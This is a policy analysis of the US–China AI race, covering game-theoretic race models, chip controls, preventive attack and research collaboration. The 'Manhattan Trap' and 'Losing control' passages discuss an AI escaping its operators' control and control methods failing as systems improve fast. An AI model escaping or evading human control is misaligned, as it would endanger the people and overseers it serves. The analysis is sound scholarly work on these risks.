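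Abiri's last objection matters most for red lines. He argues that a country that removes safeguards to get ahead also makes it easier for its enemies to obtain dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons. If he is right, a government could want some limits even while trying to win.

Abiri also finds that officials and companies in both the United States and China use competition as an argument against regulation. This is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The statement may still be true of that story, but Chinese companies now use fear of a rival too.

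### Whether talk of a race could start one

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. They separated the dangers of such talk from those of an actual race and those of one side winning. Governments that think they are in a race may see rivals as enemies and safety work as delay, and so help start one. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the Bennett School of Public Policy's anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) similarly argues that the idea of a race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

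There is some evidence of this, but most of it is indirect. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark shows how US talk of a race could weaken those people's position, but a single remark can't show how much influence they lost.

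The clearest cycle of action and reaction is in trade. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls provoke Chinese countermeasures, which then prompt further action from Washington. Rhodium's analysts worry that a cornered China would look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The controls would probably have angered Beijing even if American officials had never mentioned a race, but talk of a race helped justify them in the United States and so may have contributed indirectly to the cycle.

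Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, so he was not reacting to DeepSeek's R1 model when he revoked it on the day of the model's release. The Chinese model did give him a justification. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. In China, there is little sign that American talk of an AI race has led Beijing to fund a crash programme for AGI, nine years after Americans began to worry about such a race.

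### Telling a race from ordinary rivalry

Countries compete over many technologies without being in an arms race. An arms race should differ from ordinary competition in how governments use chips, what they keep secret and how they react to each other's progress.

| What to watch | In a race to AGI | In ordinary rivalry | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state directs most advanced chips to a few frontier labs | Companies buy chips for many purposes | Transformer found no such move in China |
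| Trade in chips | Each side withholds its best chips and buys all it can | Trade continues, with some protection for domestic firms | Mixed: Washington has both loosened and tightened its controls, and Beijing limited H200 imports |
| Secrecy | Labs stop publishing and governments restrict researchers' travel | Labs publish when it helps their business | Mixed: Chinese labs still publish many models, but Beijing reportedly warned AI leaders not to visit the United States |
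| Safety rules | Governments drop rules when the rival advances | Governments set rules mainly for domestic reasons | Mixed: American officials cite China when they oppose rules, while Beijing has kept its testing requirements |

The evidence does not fit either pattern neatly. Washington often talks as though it were in a race, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which a consistent racer would not do. Beijing competes hard for markets and technical independence but has not made AGI its main goal. This could change quickly. If the Chinese government began moving chips from ordinary businesses to one or two frontier labs, or told those labs to stop publishing their best models, the case that it was racing would be much stronger.

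The best test of either government's motives would be for the other side to slow down verifiably. A government racing only out of fear should then be willing to slow down too, whereas one that wanted AGI for its own sake would carry on. Neither government has tried this.

People who say there is a race can fairly reply that labs under pressure from rivals are dangerous whatever the contest is called. But what an agreement could achieve depends on who is racing whom, and for what. If American labs are mainly racing each other, an agreement with Beijing would leave most of the pressure in place unless it also bound every leading American lab. And if Beijing cares more about adoption than AGI, it might readily accept a limit on superintelligence but refuse any limit on the open models that Chinese companies give away.

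## How racing changes safety choices and the risk of war

Developers who fear that a rival will overtake them have a reason to skip precautions, whether that rival is Chinese or American. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this incentive, which later work on AI races still builds on. The model gives a rough idea of how much a lead can improve safety, and of what else might improve it.

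### How a close rival erodes safety

The model allows any number of teams, but the two-team case is the simplest. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. The probability of avoiding disaster is the winner's s, and the loser's precautions make no difference because it never finishes.

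Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − D. Whether it wants to depends on two payoffs:

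- If the follower undercuts the leader, it wins and avoids disaster with probability just under s − D, so its expected payoff is just under s − D.
- If the follower stays behind, the leader wins and avoids disaster with probability s, so the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The follower gains by undercutting the leader when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader that chose more safety than D/e would lose, so each team keeps lowering its safety in response to the other until the leader reaches D/e and the follower no longer gains by taking more risk. The leader's safety is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

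A lead of 0.2 means the leader is ahead by a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save 15 months, for instance, a lead of 0.2 would be three months. Nobody knows how much time dropping them would actually save.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. The follower gets nothing if it loses, so it will accept any risk that lets it win. The leader therefore takes only as many precautions as it can while staying ahead of a follower that takes none. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. Increasing the lead to 0.5 while keeping enmity at 1 has the same effect.

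People who want the United States to secure its lead and people who want better relations with China can therefore both cite the model. But one policy can affect both the lead and enmity. If tighter chip controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. We can't learn from the model whether chip controls cause that much hostility, but anyone who defends them as a safety measure needs some estimate of it.

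D is also the lead over the nearest rival. An American lab's nearest rival is usually another American lab, so holding China back may not increase D. Adding competitors also raises the risk of disaster, at least when every team knows how capable the others are. With enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

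### Adding a safety floor

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no agreed minimum standard, but one is easy to add. Suppose again that the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, and that both teams promise never to let safety fall below 0.6. The leader can then choose 0.8 and still win, because the follower can no longer undercut it. The risk falls from 80% to 20%, and the ranking stays the same. Supporters of early red lines hope for something close to this.

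However, the follower has a strong incentive to cheat. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by going slightly below 0.6, a breach that an inspector could easily miss. The risk would then be about 40%. A leader worried about this might lower its own safety to the floor, but the follower could still win with safety just under 0.4, which would raise the risk to about 60%. A leader that expected such cheating would ignore the floor too, and the risk would return to the original 80%.

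| Lead | Enmity | What the teams do | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | Race without a floor | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Race without a floor | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Race without a floor | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | Both keep a floor of 0.6 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | Leader chooses 0.8, follower goes just below the floor | Just under 0.6 | About 40% |
| 0.2 | 1 | Leader stays at 0.6, follower ignores the floor | Just under 0.4 | About 60% |

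With these numbers, a minimum safety standard that both teams follow helps more than either a longer lead or a friendlier rival. But its benefit depends almost entirely on enforcement, whereas a longer lead helps without the rival's consent.

### What the model leaves out

The percentages are much less trustworthy than the general direction of the results. In the model, teams make one choice and can't pause, share research or negotiate. Precautions always slow them down, although in reality some safety work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, has also made AI products more useful. Because e is never higher than 1, the model also leaves out any team hostile enough to prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

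Oddly, the risk in the model is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams under the same assumptions as before, the risk is 50% when neither knows who is ahead and 67% when both do. If the model is right, American and Chinese labs should perhaps tell each other less about their capabilities.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion because the firms in its model can react to each other. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while knowledge about safety improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking away becomes more tempting.

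The two results are compatible. Learning that a rival is close can make a developer reckless if all it can do is race. But if two sides are holding back only because each expects the other to, each needs to find out quickly when the other stops holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to governments considering an agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that profit-seeking firms will sometimes slow down even when no government forces them to. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, and when it is high, only pacing is stable. They wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. American officials may dislike the pacing strategy they study, though, because the leader stops and waits while the follower keeps racing to catch up, so the leader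 may lose its lead.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

When Bessent said that the United States can't pause because China won't, he was describing something like a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back, so a promise to hold back means little without enforcement. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone, and each prefers to cooperate as long as they expect the other to. If the AI race is more like a stag hunt, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough to keep both from racing.

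*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) shows that the same contest can be either game. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

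A country that accelerates while the other holds back raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this value is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt.

Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.3, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. One country's payoffs are then:

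| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| The other accelerates alone | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 5 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever the other country does. When c is 2, it does better by holding back if the other holds back, but by accelerating if it expects the other to accelerate.

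The payoffs also determine how much trust an agreement would need. A country does better on average by holding back if the probability that the other side will also hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by c. With a gain of 1.2, a country has to be more than 60% confident in the other side's restraint when c is 2, but only more than 24% confident when c is 5. If c is smaller than the gain, accelerating is the better choice even when the other side is certain to hold back.

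The model makes two assumptions that matter for the United States and China. The first is that both countries see the danger in the same way. If Washington thought c was 1 and Beijing thought it was 2, Washington would accelerate, and Beijing would have to follow even though it would have preferred mutual restraint. The second is that all the danger arises as soon as one country accelerates, so the other adds none by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country could sensibly hold back even while its rival raced.

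In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose each round whether to cooperate or race, until one of them builds AGI. When the gain from racing is larger than the shared harm, cooperation is easier to sustain if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. The temptation to stop cooperating grows as AGI gets closer. This is a better argument for agreeing early than the claim that governments have nothing to lose by renouncing a capability they don't yet have.

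People disagree about which game countries are playing largely because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival's superiority is an immediate threat and misaligned AI a more distant one. It defines national security as a country's own capability minus a share of its rival's. This formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both countries, so racing is the expected result.

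*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, weighs the benefit of winning the race against the risk of disaster. It replies to Hunter Ash's argument that countries can't deter each other from building AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". According to the post, building alone is attractive only if the chance of a safe victory, multiplied by how good it would be, exceeds the chance of doom, multiplied by how bad it would be. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a country should prefer mutual restraint once the chance of doom passes 10%. Amodei and Elon Musk have both estimated that chance at 10% or more.

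The arithmetic is right, but neither of them decides American policy, and Trump has said the things they warn about won't happen. Ash also has a point about timing, because a country can respond to a rival's nuclear weapons by building its own, but it may have no chance to respond to a superintelligence built in secret. Even in a stag hunt, then, countries need some way to check that nobody is secretly building one.

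*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the Armstrong model by allowing the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of a safe victory. States can pause completely or race with a 15% chance of disaster. If they fear disaster enough, both pause. If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. If they fear it less still, both race. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly level.

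In another case, the leader wants to pause but the laggard keeps going because it sees a small chance to overtake. A comfortable lead might therefore make the United States willing to stop without persuading China to join it. The paper describes the conditions for a stable moratorium as limited at present but improving as people worry more about AI. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The paper also relies heavily on open letters and polls, which are weak evidence of how Chinese or American leaders weigh the danger.

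### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. It grants two assumptions that supporters of an American "Manhattan Project" generally make: that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to know this.

If so, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished. The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no one to race. It might keep the project secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader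 would have no time to spare for safety.

Racing won't keep the United States ahead for long if rivals can steal its research, but rivals who can't steal it have more reason to use force.

The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would threaten its own country if it escaped. A sudden, decisive advantage also implies that AI is improving extremely fast, so control methods that worked on weaker systems might fail before anyone could replace them. Even if the AI obeyed its operators, they would have enough power to overthrow the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

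Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. They say a race would be so dangerous that verification could keep both sides from racing even if it were far from perfect. The calculation with c above supports this, since the confidence a country needs falls as the shared danger rises.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against someone like Aschenbrenner, who expected superintelligence to be decisive. It has little force against anyone who wants an ordinary lead in chips and software, and they themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman are also too optimistic about what rational governments would do. A ruler might welcome the extra power at home that they consider a danger. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely could also race rationally, even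 if its citizens disagreed.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three kinds: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might lead to war, and humans might lose control of AI.

The risks of racing include being overtaken, because at most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it need not be the one that is ahead at the start. If China isn't racing now, an American sprint could prompt it to start, and China could eventually win. This risk is a good reason not to provoke a race. Once a race has begun, however, it is a poor reason for one country to slow down alone, since doing so could also cause that country to fall behind.

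An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI would give leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with its "dead hand" system. Because AI is hard to count, each side might also overestimate its own strength and expect to win. A state could even be losing without knowing it if a rival had hacked its systems.

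Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop incoming missiles, leaving a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks these methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He may well be right, but a government that wrongly believed its weapons were vulnerable might still be quicker to fire in a crisis.

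Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in major military actions. This addresses the danger of automation, but not the fear that a rival is about to make a breakthrough.

### Preventive attack

A preventive attack is one a state launches because it expects to be much weaker later. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if necessary, escalate to bombing data centres.

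Hendrycks and colleagues say the leading AI powers are already in this position because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They propose making it more stable by moving data centres away from cities, making activity in them more visible, and telling rivals in advance what steps an escalation would involve. Their scheme amounts to a red line that each side enforces by itself, without a signed agreement.

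It would still have to be clear. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, deterrence works only if a rival knows which activity is forbidden, others can monitor it, and the threat is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not believable because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

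These objections are persuasive against bombing but weaker against covert sabotage. A government could try to corrupt a training run at much less risk, although this might only delay the project and would probably have to be repeated. If sabotage were frequent, a lab whose training run failed for ordinary reasons might blame the other country, and the two governments would have trouble proving what had happened.

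Root (2026) is similarly pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest model of the US–China contest, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the situation less stable. The conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

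Rendall and colleagues consider a preventive war unlikely but possible. They point out that the research would look harmless and that many officials would dismiss its danger as science fiction. They think an attack would become more plausible if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, so nuclear weapons don't rule out such gambles. But it also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and did not do it. An AI race seems more likely to lead to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, because the two countries already have a serious dispute there.

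Whether a race leads to war may depend largely on what leaders believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might push a state to attack a rival preventively. The newsletter Import AI summarised the paper's answer as that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This complicates efforts to warn governments about superintelligence, because a leader who takes the warning seriously has more reason to accept a joint limit but also more reason to fear a rival's project and attack it. Warnings are therefore safer when they come with a proposal that both countries could accept.

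In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first, and it can prepare without anyone else's agreement. But resilience against Chinese weapons would offer limited protection against an American AI that its developers could not control.

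### Losing control

A race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for alignment research, draws people and money away from it, and encourages secrecy, which makes mistakes harder for outsiders to spot. Rendall and colleagues add that the least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the groups running them dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could compete with today's leading labs, but the least careful developer could still decide the outcome even if there were only a handful, since they may honestly disagree about what is safe.

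Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who think this way about AI would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of it to avoid falling behind. In the Armstrong model, such officials have an enmity of 1, the level at which a narrow lead improves safety least.

Being ahead does not protect a country from this danger, and neither does the threat of retaliation, which might not deter an uncontrolled AI. But the two countries' interests conflict least on this danger, since each would suffer if a lab in the other lost control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that whichever country finds a way to align such systems has good reason to share it with the other, even if the two never agree on a limit.

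## Joint research and the movement of researchers

American and Chinese AI researchers write papers together, study at the same universities and build on each other's methods. These ties are weaker than the commonly cited numbers suggest, and both governments have made them harder to maintain. Supporters of cooperation sometimes take them as a sign that the two countries could also agree on limits, but they are better evidence of what scientists want than of what governments would accept.

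### Joint papers

The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries. The count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. In July 2025, Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reported that China was still the top AI research partner of the United States. One reason is that many Chinese researchers trained in the United States and kept close ties with their colleagues there, as Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, has pointed out.

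The US and China publish so many AI papers that they would share many even if their researchers picked partners at random. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the actual number of joint papers between each pair of countries with the number expected if only each country's overall amount of collaboration and number of partners mattered. The study makes this comparison for each year from 1990 to 2021, using almost two million AI papers.

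Between 2000 and 2021, US–China joint papers and citations both increased, but they fell increasingly short of the estimate. In the last five years of the data, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. The method shows that the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but not that politics caused it. The shortfall was already growing before relations became so hostile.

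Growth in joint US–China AI papers had almost stopped by 2021. Stanford's 2023 AI Index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found that the number of these papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but rose only 2.1% in 2021. The Emerging Technology Observatory put that year's growth at about 3%. Joint work in AI still held up better than in science as a whole, where US–China papers peaked in 2019 and fell in 2020 and 2021, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). The pandemic makes those two years difficult to interpret.

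The trend also depends on whether joint papers are measured as a share of American or Chinese papers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers nearly 500,000 papers published up to 2021. American papers became more likely to have a Chinese co-author, while Chinese papers became slightly less likely to have an American one after 2017. The joint papers are the same in both calculations, so the difference arises because China's total output grew faster. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes a similar point about 20 fields of research. The share of China's papers with international co-authors fell in all 20 between 2018 and 2022, but this can simply mean that more Chinese scientists are working with each other.

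Li and colleagues analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. From 2020 to 2024, work between the United States and China made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration, more than any other pair of countries. In machine learning, which includes much of the basic research behind today's models, the figure was about 8%. Both figures are shares of international collaboration, so the shares of all papers would be much smaller.

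Li and colleagues also measured the share of all co-author pairs who worked in different countries. In machine learning it was only about 5%, the lowest of the five subfields. Larger teams can push this share down. For example, a paper by nine people in Beijing and one in Boston counts as international, but only 9 of its 45 pairs cross a border. Team size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the share of machine-learning papers with any international collaboration fell too. Li and colleagues suspect that worsening US–China relations are responsible, but they didn't test this.

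Chinese and American AI researchers attend the same conferences. NeurIPS, one of the most selective in AI, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. Tsinghua University was the most common author affiliation, followed by Google, according to figures from the research group AI World, reported by the technology news site KrASIA. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), who did the analysis for AI World, identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. These rankings don't measure how often Chinese and American researchers work together.

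The most influential AI papers are still quite international. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year and credits each paper to every country where it has an author. Between 2021 and 2024, American credits fell from 64 to 46 and Chinese credits rose from 33 to 41. The ten places listed for 2024 have 155 credits in total, so many of the 100 papers must have authors in more than one place.

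*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) found that joint papers have more impact than those the two countries produce separately. This may partly be because successful researchers find it easier to attract partners abroad. But if collaboration itself improves the work, a government that discourages it hurts its own chances in the competition.

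### Where leading researchers study and work

Analysts often use NeurIPS authors as a sample of the world's leading AI researchers. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* classifies these authors by where they took their first degree. So does *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. A newer analysis by *The Economist*, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, looked at where researchers began their careers.

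| NeurIPS | Share from China | Whom the analysts counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 14% | Authors with a first degree from China | MIT Technology Review |
| 2018 | About 25% | Authors with a first degree from China | MIT Technology Review |
| 2019 | 29% | Authors with a first degree from China | MacroPolo |
| 2022 | 47% | Authors with a first degree from China | MacroPolo |
| 2025 | 50% | Presenters who began their careers in China | City AM |

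These figures give some support to Huang's claim that China has half of the world's AI researchers. About half of the people at one elite conference started out in China. But many of them work elsewhere. In 2022 Chinese institutions employed or taught 28% of the leading researchers and American ones 42%, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

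The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* comes closer to supporting Huang. It claims that China now has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, but that comparison leaves out India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries. Huang is therefore roughly right about where top researchers come from, but the figures don't show that half of the world's AI researchers work in China. Conference papers are also an imperfect guide to frontier labs, since some of the best engineers publish very little.

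American AI research depends heavily on people from China. Of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% were from China and 37% from the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, which used MacroPolo's data. American institutions had 42% of all leading researchers, so about 16% of the world's total were people from China working or studying in the United States. That share was almost the same in 2019.

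Over those three years, however, the share of the world's leading researchers who came from China grew from 29% to 47%. The proportion of these Chinese researchers working at American institutions therefore fell from 56% to roughly a third. The United States seems to have kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had, while many of the newer ones never moved there.

Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers from China in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, 10 had gone to Chinese institutions and 3 were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. The sample is small, but even with a generous margin of error, most of these researchers stayed through a very bad period in US-China relations.

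A few departures can matter a great deal, though. One of the ten who left for China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote widely cited papers with prominent American researchers. He makes up only one per cent of the sample, but in 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which is now one of the strongest competitors American labs face.

### Visas and travel restrictions

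Chinese researchers have had more trouble entering and staying in the United States since about 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, talk of banning Chinese students altogether, and customs officials who searched researchers' phones and computers. The number of Chinese students in American higher education fell from 373,000 in 2019–20 to 289,000 in 2022–23, according to *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (2024). The pandemic explains some of the drop, and the figures cover every subject, not just AI.

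The Trump administration then took inconsistent positions. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later, Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A student choosing where to do a five-year doctorate has good reason to worry about a policy that changes this often.

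Stanford HAI reports that the net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States dropped from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on a rolling 12-month average. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a similar fall of 89% in AI talent migration. These numbers are poor evidence about movement between the United States and China, including whether Chinese researchers are going home, because Zeki, the company that supplied the flow data, identifies researchers outside China. They do suggest that the United States has become less attractive to researchers in general.

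Beijing has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state companies. 吳 (2026) explains in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, that Beijing extended these restrictions to private AI labs in 2026. By May, leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad.

New national rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, adds that the authorities can stop people who break technology export rules from leaving. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip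 executives now also needed permission to travel, even for a short holiday. Its sources expected the requirement to be extended to more people.

One cause of the curbs was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which Beijing eventually ordered Meta to undo. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarizing Bloomberg's report, notes that the curbs could force ambitious researchers to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. The policy may therefore keep today's experts in the country but encourage some younger researchers to leave before they are important enough to need permission.

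These restrictions affect technical exchanges on safety as well as recruitment. The people who best understand what Chinese frontier models can do now need approval to travel, so any such exchange will include only those whom Beijing chooses to send.

### How ideas travel without co-authors

Researchers can use foreign ideas without having a partner abroad. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, a RAND study by Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), compared the topics of English-language AI papers from the two countries up to 2018. In the 2000s, China's mix of topics looked more like America's in the 1990s than America's at the time. American researchers published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987, for instance, and Chinese researchers did not match that number until 1993. After 2010, the two countries' topics became very similar.

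Ish and colleagues found no sign that relations between the two governments affected any of this. But their data end before the major US chip controls of 2022 and leave out papers in Chinese. A search for "machine learning" found 4,365 papers from China in the database they used, while the equivalent search of a Chinese database found 10,733. Chinese researchers can generally read American work, but far fewer American researchers can read Chinese work, so China may benefit more from the exchange than joint papers alone suggest.

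Ideas now move between the two countries much faster, and in both directions. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published residual connections, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Google researchers used them two years later in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, including Chinese ones. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, an American researcher, released a training method called Muon. Moonshot adapted it to large models within months and used it to train Kimi K2. American researchers have adopted a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek published in 2024, which needs less computing power than earlier forms.

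None of this would appear in a count of joint papers. Open-weight models and distillation transfer even more, since they pass on some of a finished model's abilities as well as the method.

The speed of this exchange both helps and hinders an agreement on red lines. A lab that publishes a good safety technique in effect gives it to the other country without a treaty. But if American labs stopped short of some dangerous capability and kept publishing the research leading towards it, Chinese labs could continue from there. An agreement that restricted what labs build might therefore also have to restrict what they publish, which many scientists who favour cooperation would dislike.

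### Joint research on safety

Chinese scientists are doing more safety research than they used to. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a newsletter article about the 2026 AI Index, describes a jump in Chinese papers on "responsible AI" in 2025, though the United States still published more in total from 2019 to 2025. The category covers bias and governance as well as alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work internally), so only some of the increase concerns loss of control.

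Lab leaders have also begun to voice similar concerns about AGI and safety. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, points to recent comments by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Tang Jie of Zhipu and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. These leaders have not yet worked together on the concerns they share, but sharing them should make it easier to start.

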